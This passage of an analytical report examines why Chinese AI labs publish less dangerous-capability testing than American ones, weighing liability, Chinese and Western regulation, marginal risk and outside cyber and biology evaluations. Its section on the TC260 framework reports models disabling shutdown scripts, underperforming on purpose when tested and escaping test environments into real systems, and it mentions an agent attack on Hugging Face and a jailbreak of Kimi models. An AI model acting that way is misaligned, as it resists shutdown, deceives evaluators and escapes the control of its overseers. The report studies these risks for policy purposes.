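Mistral received the lowest overall score in the AI Safety Index, although the European Union (EU) is introducing stricter product liability than either China or the United States. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect when one seems likely but the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove in the usual way.

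The new rules apply only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The index used evidence up to June, when the 1985 directive still applied and its coverage of software was uncertain. Mistral's poor result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the new directive once it is in force. It does suggest that the prospect of strict liability was not enough to make Mistral test, even though the company had known the starting date for about a year and a half.

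The directive also doesn't cover all the harm that dangerous capabilities could cause. It covers death, injury, psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a company's own losses. After an attack on a hospital, for example, an injured person could claim under the directive, but a business that lost money could not.

The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, such as a volunteer's project. Mistral and Alibaba are less certain to qualify, because they give away weights but sell related services. If a developer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or the developer's European representative, which could lead European customers to ask Chinese labs for more evidence of testing.

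### Whether liability fits the record of testing

The leading American labs tested for dangerous capabilities before anyone sued over a chatbot death. In March 2023, OpenAI described testing whether GPT-4 could help with weapons and cyberattacks and whether it could replicate autonomously. Anthropic published its safety framework that September. Garcia filed her suit more than a year later. These labs may have worried about lawsuits in general, but no case had yet shown that they needed such tests.

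The suits that followed mostly concern how chatbots treat users in crisis. The plaintiffs in San Francisco allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicide, and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. Testing the model on virology questions or simulated cyberattacks would not have prevented the harm they allege to their children.

There are signs that the lawsuits affected this kind of testing. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. It was also under pressure from the press and regulators, so the lawsuit may not have been the main reason. But the formula predicts this change, because these harms can be traced to the company and it can afford to pay for them.

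Some newer cases do concern loss of control. The eight states cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They want a court to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

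On 12 November, four non-profit groups sued five American companies to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups are suing under California's unfair competition law and say they have had to divert money from other work. The plaintiffs' announcement, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), emphasises biological weapons and cyberattacks.

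These suits could eventually give labs a direct legal reason to run dangerous-capability evaluations, but they came too late to explain the tests that the AI Safety Index counted. None of them names a Chinese company, so the gap in testing could widen if they succeed.

Liability does not explain the differences among US labs well. Meta has far more assets than Anthropic and a long history of being sued, and it reached a major settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026. Liability should therefore give Meta more reason to test. Yet Meta got a lower grade than Anthropic for risk assessment, as did xAI, which faces the same courts.

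### Insurers, investors and future lawsuits

Liability may influence labs through insurers and investors as well as through court judgments. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can require safety tests or charge untested labs more. But in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, and an insurer that uses them has no reason to pay for tests of the excluded risks.

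Investors have more at stake, since a shareholder in OpenAI could lose a large part of an investment worth hundreds of billions of dollars if a court stopped the company from releasing models. Labs also know that legal claims can be expensive, since Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied. But investors can also profit from faster releases, and a copyright settlement gives a lab more reason to check its training data than to test for biological weapons.

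A better reply is that labs test because they fear future suits. The first catastrophic accident could lead to claims larger than any so far, and a lab that foresaw them would have had good reason to test in 2023 without waiting for a judgment. ChinaTalk notes that some Western evaluation companies sell to customers worried about liability, so this concern leads to at least some testing. The same companies also sell to customers worried about their reputation or future regulation, and nobody has measured how much each concern contributes.

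Fear of lawsuits should have affected xAI and Meta too, which is again the difficulty with this explanation. It may have led labs that already wanted to test to do more testing, while making little difference to labs that did not.

ChinaTalk predicts that Chinese regulators will tighten liability rules for AI agents and leave companies to work out how to comply. If executives faced criminal liability for what an agent did, they would want evaluators to attack the system and find its weaknesses, because a list of blocked words would be of little use. The threat of prosecution could then lead to more testing in China, even if damages stayed as low as they are now.

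### Test results as evidence in court

A lab that documents a danger may create evidence for people who later sue it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend stalked her. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed it, and that an employee restored it the next day. If this is true, the flag from OpenAI's own safety system is some of her best evidence that the company knew he was dangerous.

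A dangerous-capability evaluation could be used in the same way. If a lab found that its model could help make a toxin and released the model anyway, and someone then used it in an attack, the victims' lawyers would read the result to the jury. The result could also support a claim for punitive damages, which depend on what the company knew.

In the United States, keeping safety test results private gives a lab limited protection, because plaintiffs can obtain them through discovery. A lab could avoid creating this evidence by not testing, but plaintiffs already cite inadequate testing as negligence. It could also have its lawyers direct the tests, since American law shields some work done in preparation for a lawsuit from discovery. A lab that did this might run more tests than it publishes.

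Publishing can also help a defendant. A clear warning makes it harder for a customer to claim that the company hid a risk, although it does not protect a stranger whom the customer attacks. Vague assurances carry more legal risk, as the eight states' claims against OpenAI show. An American lab that makes statements about safety has good legal reasons to make them specific and to have results that support them.

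In China, by contrast, a claimant can rarely force a lab to reveal a test that nobody outside the lab knows about. A lab that publishes a bad result gives claimants evidence it could otherwise have kept private. Weak discovery could therefore discourage Chinese labs from publishing tests they have already run. Neither a shortage of chips nor competition can easily explain why a lab would withhold those results.

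But the amounts at stake in Chinese courts are probably too small for this to matter much to a large company. Fear of foreign courts would be a stronger motive, mainly for companies with property abroad, such as Alibaba. DeepSeek published unflattering jailbreak results for R1, so it evidently did not consider them too risky to release.

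## What regulators require labs to test

China has required labs to test models before launch since August 2023, earlier than any American state, yet its labs publish less safety testing than American ones. The regulatory explanation is that Chinese labs test mainly for prohibited content, because that is what the state checks, and give the results to the regulator instead of the public.

### The Chinese filing process

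China's Interim Measures for generative AI services require a company to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase is vague enough to cover most chatbots. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company has to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

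The company first writes a safety report of more than 100 pages on its training data and security measures. A vendor that sells help with writing these reports told ChinaTalk that some industries need over 500 pages. The company then compiles its list of blocked terms and tests its model on a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions. The model has to answer some sensitive questions acceptably and refuse others, without refusing ordinary ones. The review then takes two to five months. A company that fails may have to start again, which can delay its launch by up to a year.

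A ChinaTalk reporter posing as a student start-up asked online vendors for quotes for help with CAC review. They quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000), and one promised to write the documents in 15 working days and refund the fee if CAC rejected them. Even the highest quote is less than 5% of what Wilson estimates a good set of pre-release evaluations would cost. Alibaba and a team of five face the same requirements, so the cost and delay are a much bigger burden for the small team. A company that builds on a model that has already passed review has less to do.

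The filing covers a service, not each update to the model behind it. DeepSeek has three registrations, far fewer than the models it has released. An update may barely change a model's answers about politics while making it much better at hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5 on the CyberGym benchmark.

The CAC publishes a list of approved services but not the safety reports behind them. A lab could therefore put 70,000 questions to its model and still be counted in SemiAnalysis's review as having disclosed nothing.

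### Safety as compliance

This system helps explain why Chinese labs treat safety as a compliance obligation, as Graylin found in July 2026. According to ChinaTalk, the CAC's rules and enforcement rarely emphasise weapons misuse or misaligned models, and regulators have hardly reacted when leading Chinese companies scored poorly on benchmarks of those risks. A lab that pays for dangerous-capability evaluations is no more likely to get its service approved.

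Chinese companies respond to what the regulator checks. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reported that in 2023 they delayed chatbot launches for months while CAC finished its rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect. More recently, IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported that new compliance requirements had led some major platforms to suspend their human-like roleplay agents, a popular kind of product, pending review.

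Chinese standard-setters have considered telling companies to pay close attention to long-term risks. Zhang and colleagues cite a February 2024 version of the filing requirements that included this instruction and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. The national standard of April 2025 instead covers content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

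### Dangerous capabilities in Chinese guidance

Official guidance covers much more than the filing does. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 under CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, or hide its real abilities.

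The framework gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test. In a third case, models broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, which resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. TC260 concludes that these behaviours make safety evaluations less reliable. It also acknowledges that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

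The risks on TC260's list are close to those that American labs test for, but OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* notes that the list also includes threats to state ideology and the loss of supplies through foreign export controls.

TC260 proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. This grading partly reflects capability, but the framework is guidance and does not legally require labs to run a particular test once a model reaches a given level. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman described the framework's contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

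TC260 could later turn the guidance into standards. AI Safety in China reports that TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March 2026, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with a vice-chair from CAICT. At its first meeting, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

Rules for AI agents may become binding first. In a May 2026 policy, CAC and two other government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Outlook India reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. The standard could require labs to test whether an agent stays within its permissions, though not necessarily whether it can help someone make a weapon.

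CAICT's tests remain voluntary. It added frontier risks to its benchmark in 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of them. It has usually published results without naming the companies, so a lab can take part without disclosing anything about a particular model. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

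### Proposals for compulsory tests

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, but in 2025 replaced it with a vaguer aim of advancing legislation for AI's sound development (Geopolitechs' *China's AI law recent developments*).

Legal scholars have also written their own drafts, which have no legal force. One that CSET translated would require developers to assess and explain the safety risks of their products. AI Safety in China describes two more recent proposals that mention extreme risks. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life, to prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. A group around the China University of Political Science and Law wants technical safety standards for frontier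 models and accountability for extreme risks.

Zhang and colleagues suggest an approach that would not need a new AI law. China's emergency-management system already divides its work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and in February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They argue that a safety framework belongs to prevention, because it sets out what a lab will do before a dangerous model exists. Regular dangerous-capability evaluations belong to monitoring, like the seismic stations that give early warning of earthquakes.

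The proposal would add two conditions to the existing filing. A company would have to keep a safety framework with several thresholds beyond its current model's abilities and test the model for catastrophic risks, perhaps with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's set of evaluations. The proposal would use a system that companies already know, but it would keep that system's weaknesses. Unless CAC required new tests for major updates, a lab could pass with one model and later replace it with a more dangerous one. The proposal would narrow the gap in disclosure only if CAC published the results or made companies publish them.

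*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, November 2026), which had contributors from the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, recommends similar tests. It calls for dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and for setting capability thresholds in advance. The report does not represent any contributor's official position, so it does not commit those companies to testing.

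### The export controls proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed rules that depend much more directly on what a model can do. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the draft would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, banning exports of 14 and requiring licences for 26. The ministries allowed a month for comments but required companies to register such exports immediately.

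Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* reports that the draft ban covers AI systems with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping isolated test environments and copying themselves. Frontier models would need a licence if they had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold.

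A lab would have to test its model for cyber and self-replication abilities to know whether the ban applied, so the draft gives Chinese labs a strong official reason to run those tests. But it also gives them a reason to keep a high score private, or to make little effort to draw out the model's full ability, because a high success rate could stop them from exporting it. None of the AI bans that Colville lists covers biological or chemical weapons.

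### What American and European laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks or evades its developer's control. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They have 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law largely leaves the choice of tests and thresholds to the developer, and the highest penalty is $1 million.

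New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which could help show whether developers ran the tests they promised.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test those models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to reduce the risks they find. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in another way. The code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that follow it write a safety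 framework with at least one risk level that no current model has reached, and estimate when their own models might pass it.

The European rules are stricter about testing than California's but require less publication. A company that follows the code sends full reports on its models to the EU's AI Office but has to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

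### Which of these laws reach Chinese labs

SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies, but it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue from affiliated companies counts, so Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu exceed the revenue threshold. Moonshot and most of the other start-ups probably earned too little in 2025 for those duties to apply to them in 2026.

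Many Chinese models probably also fall below the computing limit. A common estimate of the calculations used in training is:

6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By those figures, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is 3% of California's threshold and a third of the European one. Newer models are larger, and Colville reports that Alibaba has promised models with five to ten trillion parameters, which could exceed both thresholds.

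The European law has a lower computing threshold and no minimum revenue. It applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and its open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. Some Chinese labs may therefore already have a legal duty to run dangerous-capability evaluations. Enforcing that duty would be harder, particularly against a lab with no European office, because the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model but can't remove copies people have already downloaded.

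### Whether regulation fits the record

When the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, the labs that had reported dangerous-capability tests were those with the clearest duty under SB 53.

| Developers in the index | Main rules then in force | Areas with reported tests (of five) |
|---|---|---|
| Five American companies | SB 53 and the EU AI Act | 4–5 |
| Mistral | EU AI Act, before fines were possible | 0 |
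| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | Chinese filing system | 0 |

The leading American labs were already testing in 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and lawmakers later made the practice compulsory for them. Zhang and colleagues count twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025, and note that these frameworks influenced the laws in California, New York and the EU.

The labs had also made promises to governments, which may have encouraged them to test. But promises without penalties had little effect on companies that were less interested in testing. Zhang and colleagues count twenty signatories of the Seoul safety commitments, eight of which had not published the framework they promised. The eight included all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

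Meta and xAI are better evidence that law can change a lab's behaviour, because both published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Even so, xAI's overall grade in the index fell, and it still disclosed little. SB 53 may get a reluctant lab to publish something, but it doesn't set a standard for how good the tests must be.

Mistral was subject to European law but still reported no dangerous-capability tests. This is only weak evidence against the regulatory explanation, because the Commission could not yet impose fines, Mistral's model may not have counted as a systemic risk, and any results it gave to the AI Office could have remained private.

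The explanation that labs test mainly what the regulator checks fits the evidence better in China, where companies as different as Alibaba and Z.ai report similarly little about dangerous capabilities.

Some Chinese labs have gone beyond the rules, however. Zhang and colleagues cite a press report that DeepSeek evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but did not publish the results. If the report is true, DeepSeek did some testing that could not be counted in the index. The same paper cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results.

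Z.ai also published its cyber results for GLM-5.3 and delayed the weights on 14 August 2026, before the most specific official warnings. On 1 September, a senior CAC official warned about models escaping test environments and attacking real systems. TC260 released its framework two weeks later. DeepSeek's safety framework came in December, after the export-control proposal. Official pressure may have strengthened a change that had already begun at Z.ai.

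Chinese rules can discourage disclosure too. Companies have to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Z.ai set up a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which it said were already public. It later took down the list and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. There are good reasons to control information about unfixed flaws, but the case shows that a Chinese lab willing to disclose more may not be free to choose how it does so.

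American law doesn't guarantee that the public will hear about every incident either. The main difference is that SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, while the assessment in a Chinese filing stays with the company and the regulator. Regulation may therefore explain more of the gap in publishing than of the gap in testing, at least since January 2026.

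### Whether content checks crowd out other tests

Content-security work could take resources away from dangerous-capability evaluation, but very little of that would be computing power. Running a bank of 70,000 questions at 2,000 tokens each would use 140 million tokens and cost about $280 at $2 per million. That is less than 1% of the 25 billion tokens in the illustrative round of dangerous-capability tests described earlier.

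The competition for staff time is more serious. Z.ai's small safety team, for example, works on jailbreaks and harmful content, which leaves it less time to build cyber or biological tests. But a company can pay a vendor a few thousand dollars to do the filing paperwork, and the larger labs can afford to hire more people.

Passing the assessment may also make managers less interested in further tests, because they can already point to months of government safety review. According to ChinaTalk, the wider safety debate is less divisive in China partly because it avoids the more fundamental questions.

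On the other hand, the filing system brings customers to evaluators such as RealAI that also work on more serious risks. It has also gotten companies used to keeping records and producing test results before a launch. Zhang and colleagues see the numerical thresholds in the 2025 standard as a sign that regulators would be willing to set similar ones for dangerous capabilities.

A red-teamer who can get a model to discuss a banned political subject can use many of the same tricks to get instructions for making a toxin, but will need a specialist to judge whether the instructions would work. A bank of questions also can't test whether an agent could break into a network over several hours.

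If the CAC added dangerous-capability tests to the filing, Chinese companies could probably start testing refusals and cyber abilities fairly quickly, using existing staff and public benchmarks. Biological tests would take longer, because the companies have had little reason to hire biologists for content checks.

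## Whether a lab behind the frontier has less need to test

A Chinese lab may test little because it thinks its models are too weak to add much danger. Attackers can already use better models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and those companies have published what their models can do. On this view, the lab has little reason to repeat those companies' tests.

The argument that labs behind the frontier have less need to test is probably right about many of the 857 models SemiAnalysis counted, since a small variant of an older model gives an attacker nothing new. It is harder to defend for the flagship models of labs only a few months behind the frontier.

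### Who makes the argument

Few Chinese labs openly argue that they need less testing because they are behind the frontier. Eric Xu of Huawei came close when he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that Americans debate. Z.ai made a version of the argument in 2025, when it declined to publish its plan for controlling artificial general intelligence because its models had not reached that level. Other companies describe their safety work only in general terms. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, lists principles such as reliability and human oversight, according to Mint.

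Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI systems produce unexpected dangers, the Americans will probably encounter them first. This reasoning applies to the government as much as to the labs, and Chinese officials may therefore believe they will have time to block a release or require a fix. Webster adds that an attacker needs skill, computing power and a motive as well as a model. He doubts that many people have the first three and lack only a better open-weight model.

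DeepSeek and Moonshot have looser rules for releasing the weights of models that are behind the frontier. DeepSeek's framework requires less when a model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model already available. Moonshot said in October that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

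Frontier labs usually set their thresholds for biological risk by what a model can help people do. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a growing consensus that a model reaches a critical threshold when it gives non-experts specialised knowledge and troubleshooting help. A lab that uses this threshold has to test its own model, even if other labs have better ones.

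### Which models count as already available

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a cyberattack that none of them could manage without AI. A closed frontier model would give each a 2% chance of success, but its developer's safeguards would stop 95% of them. A follower's open-weight model would give each only a 1% chance, but none of them would be stopped.

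| What attackers can already use | Expected attacks before the release | After the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed frontier model with safeguards | 1 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| The same model, plus an older open-weight model that gives a 0.9% chance | 9.55 | 10.5 | 0.95 |
| A closed frontier model whose safeguards stop nobody | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Although the follower's model is half as useful to an attacker, it increases the number of attacks more than tenfold in the first case because it helps the people whom the frontier lab turned away. A stronger model makes a weaker one harmless only if attackers can use the stronger one freely.

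Moonshot's phrase "absolute frontier" seems to include closed models. If it does, the company could release weights that match the models American labs keep behind safeguards. DeepSeek's comparison with other open-weight models is stricter, but ten releases that each add 0.95 attacks would together add as many as the single release in the first case.

Both rules also require testing, because a lab can't know that its model is worse at hacking than an existing one until it has measured how well its model hacks. Low marginal risk may justify lighter safeguards or fewer tests, but a lab needs some test results to show that the risk is low.

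### How far behind the Chinese labs are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the index can't place individual models very precisely. Its confidence interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) overlaps with the one for GPT-5.5 (155 to 166).

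*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lag in hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, ran its own tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

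| Test | Chinese model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

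AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the labs behind the frontier were catching up in hacking. They were not clearly catching up in general. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the overall gap had widened slightly since October 2025. AISI did not make a special effort to draw out the models' full abilities, so the true cyber lag may be a little shorter than it measured. But its simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

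A lag of a few months also leaves little time to learn from the leading lab's tests. Testers reportedly needed two months to find some dangerous capabilities in GPT-4. If an American lab took that long to find a new danger and published it immediately, a lab four months behind would have two months to respond. It would have less time if the American lab delayed publication, and no warning if the American lab kept the finding private.

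### Why a leader's results do not transfer

Two models with similar average scores can have very different abilities. Within a day of its announcement, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for front-end coding, The Wire China reports. But when CAISI and AISI tested K3 on the 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Inferring K3's hacking ability from its coding rank would have produced an overestimate, and the same method could underestimate another model.

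Moonshot may have got part of K3's ability from an American model. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's technology, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder suggests this could explain K3's weak cyber results. If the accusation is true, K3 might closely resemble Claude in some subjects and hardly at all in others, so Anthropic's test results for Claude would be a poor guide to K3.

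Labs can have trouble predicting what even their own next model will be able to do. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the training done after a model has learned from its main body of text. Its scores for exploiting security flaws more than doubled, and Z.ai said that cyber capability had developed faster than it expected. If Z.ai could not foresee this from its own previous model, it could hardly have foreseen it from OpenAI's system cards.

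Price affects risk too. At list prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro gets less far in each.

A frontier lab can monitor how its model is used, deny access to particular users and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these safeguards on release, so the model is more dangerous than a frontier lab's model with the same capability score.

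This gives a lab that releases weights more reason to test beforehand, even if it is behind the frontier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, argues that developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks effectively. Outside evaluators usually test models too late to provide that evidence. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model, and AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public.

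A lab behind the frontier can still save a lot of work by using the threat lists, thresholds and question sets that leading labs have published, which are useful for testing any model. It therefore has less excuse for doing no testing.

### What outside tests found

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI also placed it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.5's biological capability "High", so GLM-5.2 may have been within months of a level that OpenAI considers dangerous.

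Z.ai may have tested for these risks despite the lack of refusals. It may have decided that refusals do little in a model whose users can remove them, or that security researchers need a model that helps them. But if Z.ai relied on GLM-5.2 being too weak to cause harm, SaferAI's results suggest it had little margin for error.

AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in tests by CAISI and AISI.

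Concordia AI compares models from 15 developers worldwide. Its report for the third quarter of 2025 found that only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests in one biology benchmark, while 35% refused fewer than 20%. On a benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks, 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100, but only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall but notably less safe in biology.

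Concordia's risk index accounts for both capability and safety. On this index, the cyber, biological and chemical risk scores of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose early and then fell, while the biological risk scores of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. The declines suggest that some labs improved their safeguards while still behind the frontier, even though they published little about how they tested those safeguards.

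Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, but in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). Concordia had launched a new version of its platform in July, so a change of method may explain part of the increase.

### Whether precautions grow as labs catch up

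If labs test little because they are behind, they should take more care as they approach the frontier. Z.ai did so in August 2026, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the model had scored above its American rivals on CyberGym. Z.ai therefore had no stronger model whose results it could rely on for that task.

The precaution ended after two weeks, when Z.ai released the weights under a permissive licence. That gives defenders a much shorter head start than the four to seven months that AISI had measured between closed and open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts this precaution with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

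After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot made its next model, K3.1 Pro, announced in October, worse at hacking by removing cyber-related material from its training text and reinforcement learning exercises. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, though some of K3's work on vulnerabilities led to no confirmed result.

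K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, which was higher than K3 but lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without these measures. Moonshot therefore slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability but did not reverse it. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores, and the measures covered only cyber risk.

Ghosh reports in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that in July the security company Mindgard got two of Moonshot's Kimi models to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Mindgard did not establish whether the answers would work, so the finding is stronger evidence about Kimi's safeguards than about its biological ability. Either Moonshot's own tests had missed the problem or it had released the models knowing about it. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and talking to Mindgard,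 and that it welcomed outside testing.

These cases fit the idea that labs take precautions where they are closest to the frontier. Chinese labs were catching up fastest in hacking, and Z.ai and Moonshot took precautions in that area. But the Chinese government was also most concerned about hacking, and its proposed export ban covered cyber tools but not biological weapons. That proposal came eight days before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, too late for the company to filter its data and retrain the model in response. Earlier official warnings could still have influenced Moonshot.

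### The Chinese debate over the strongest weights

Webster argues that the Chinese government could at any time stop companies from releasing model weights, so it must have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI and called for better protection against loss of control in the same speech, which Webster reads as an unresolved tension. He thinks a serious cyber incident, or proof that a model could help create a pathogen, might lead officials to intervene, possibly by requiring safeguards without banning open releases.

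The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, sees signs that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open-weight models. Such a system could free most small models from extra work while requiring tests of the few that approach the frontier. It would keep the sensible part of the marginal-risk argument if regulators assigned tiers by measuring what models can do. If they relied on developers' own descriptions, a lab could avoid tests by saying its model is behind the frontier.

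Release decisions are a poor guide to how dangerous companies think their models are. Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed, but released the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 model and sought a share of the revenue from companies that host it. Webster thinks business reasons best explain the Qwen 3.6 decision. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from the Chinese university centre Tsinghua CISS, also treats whether to release weights as a question of public benefit, and discusses how far open models can serve as global public goods.

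### Separating low need from lack of means

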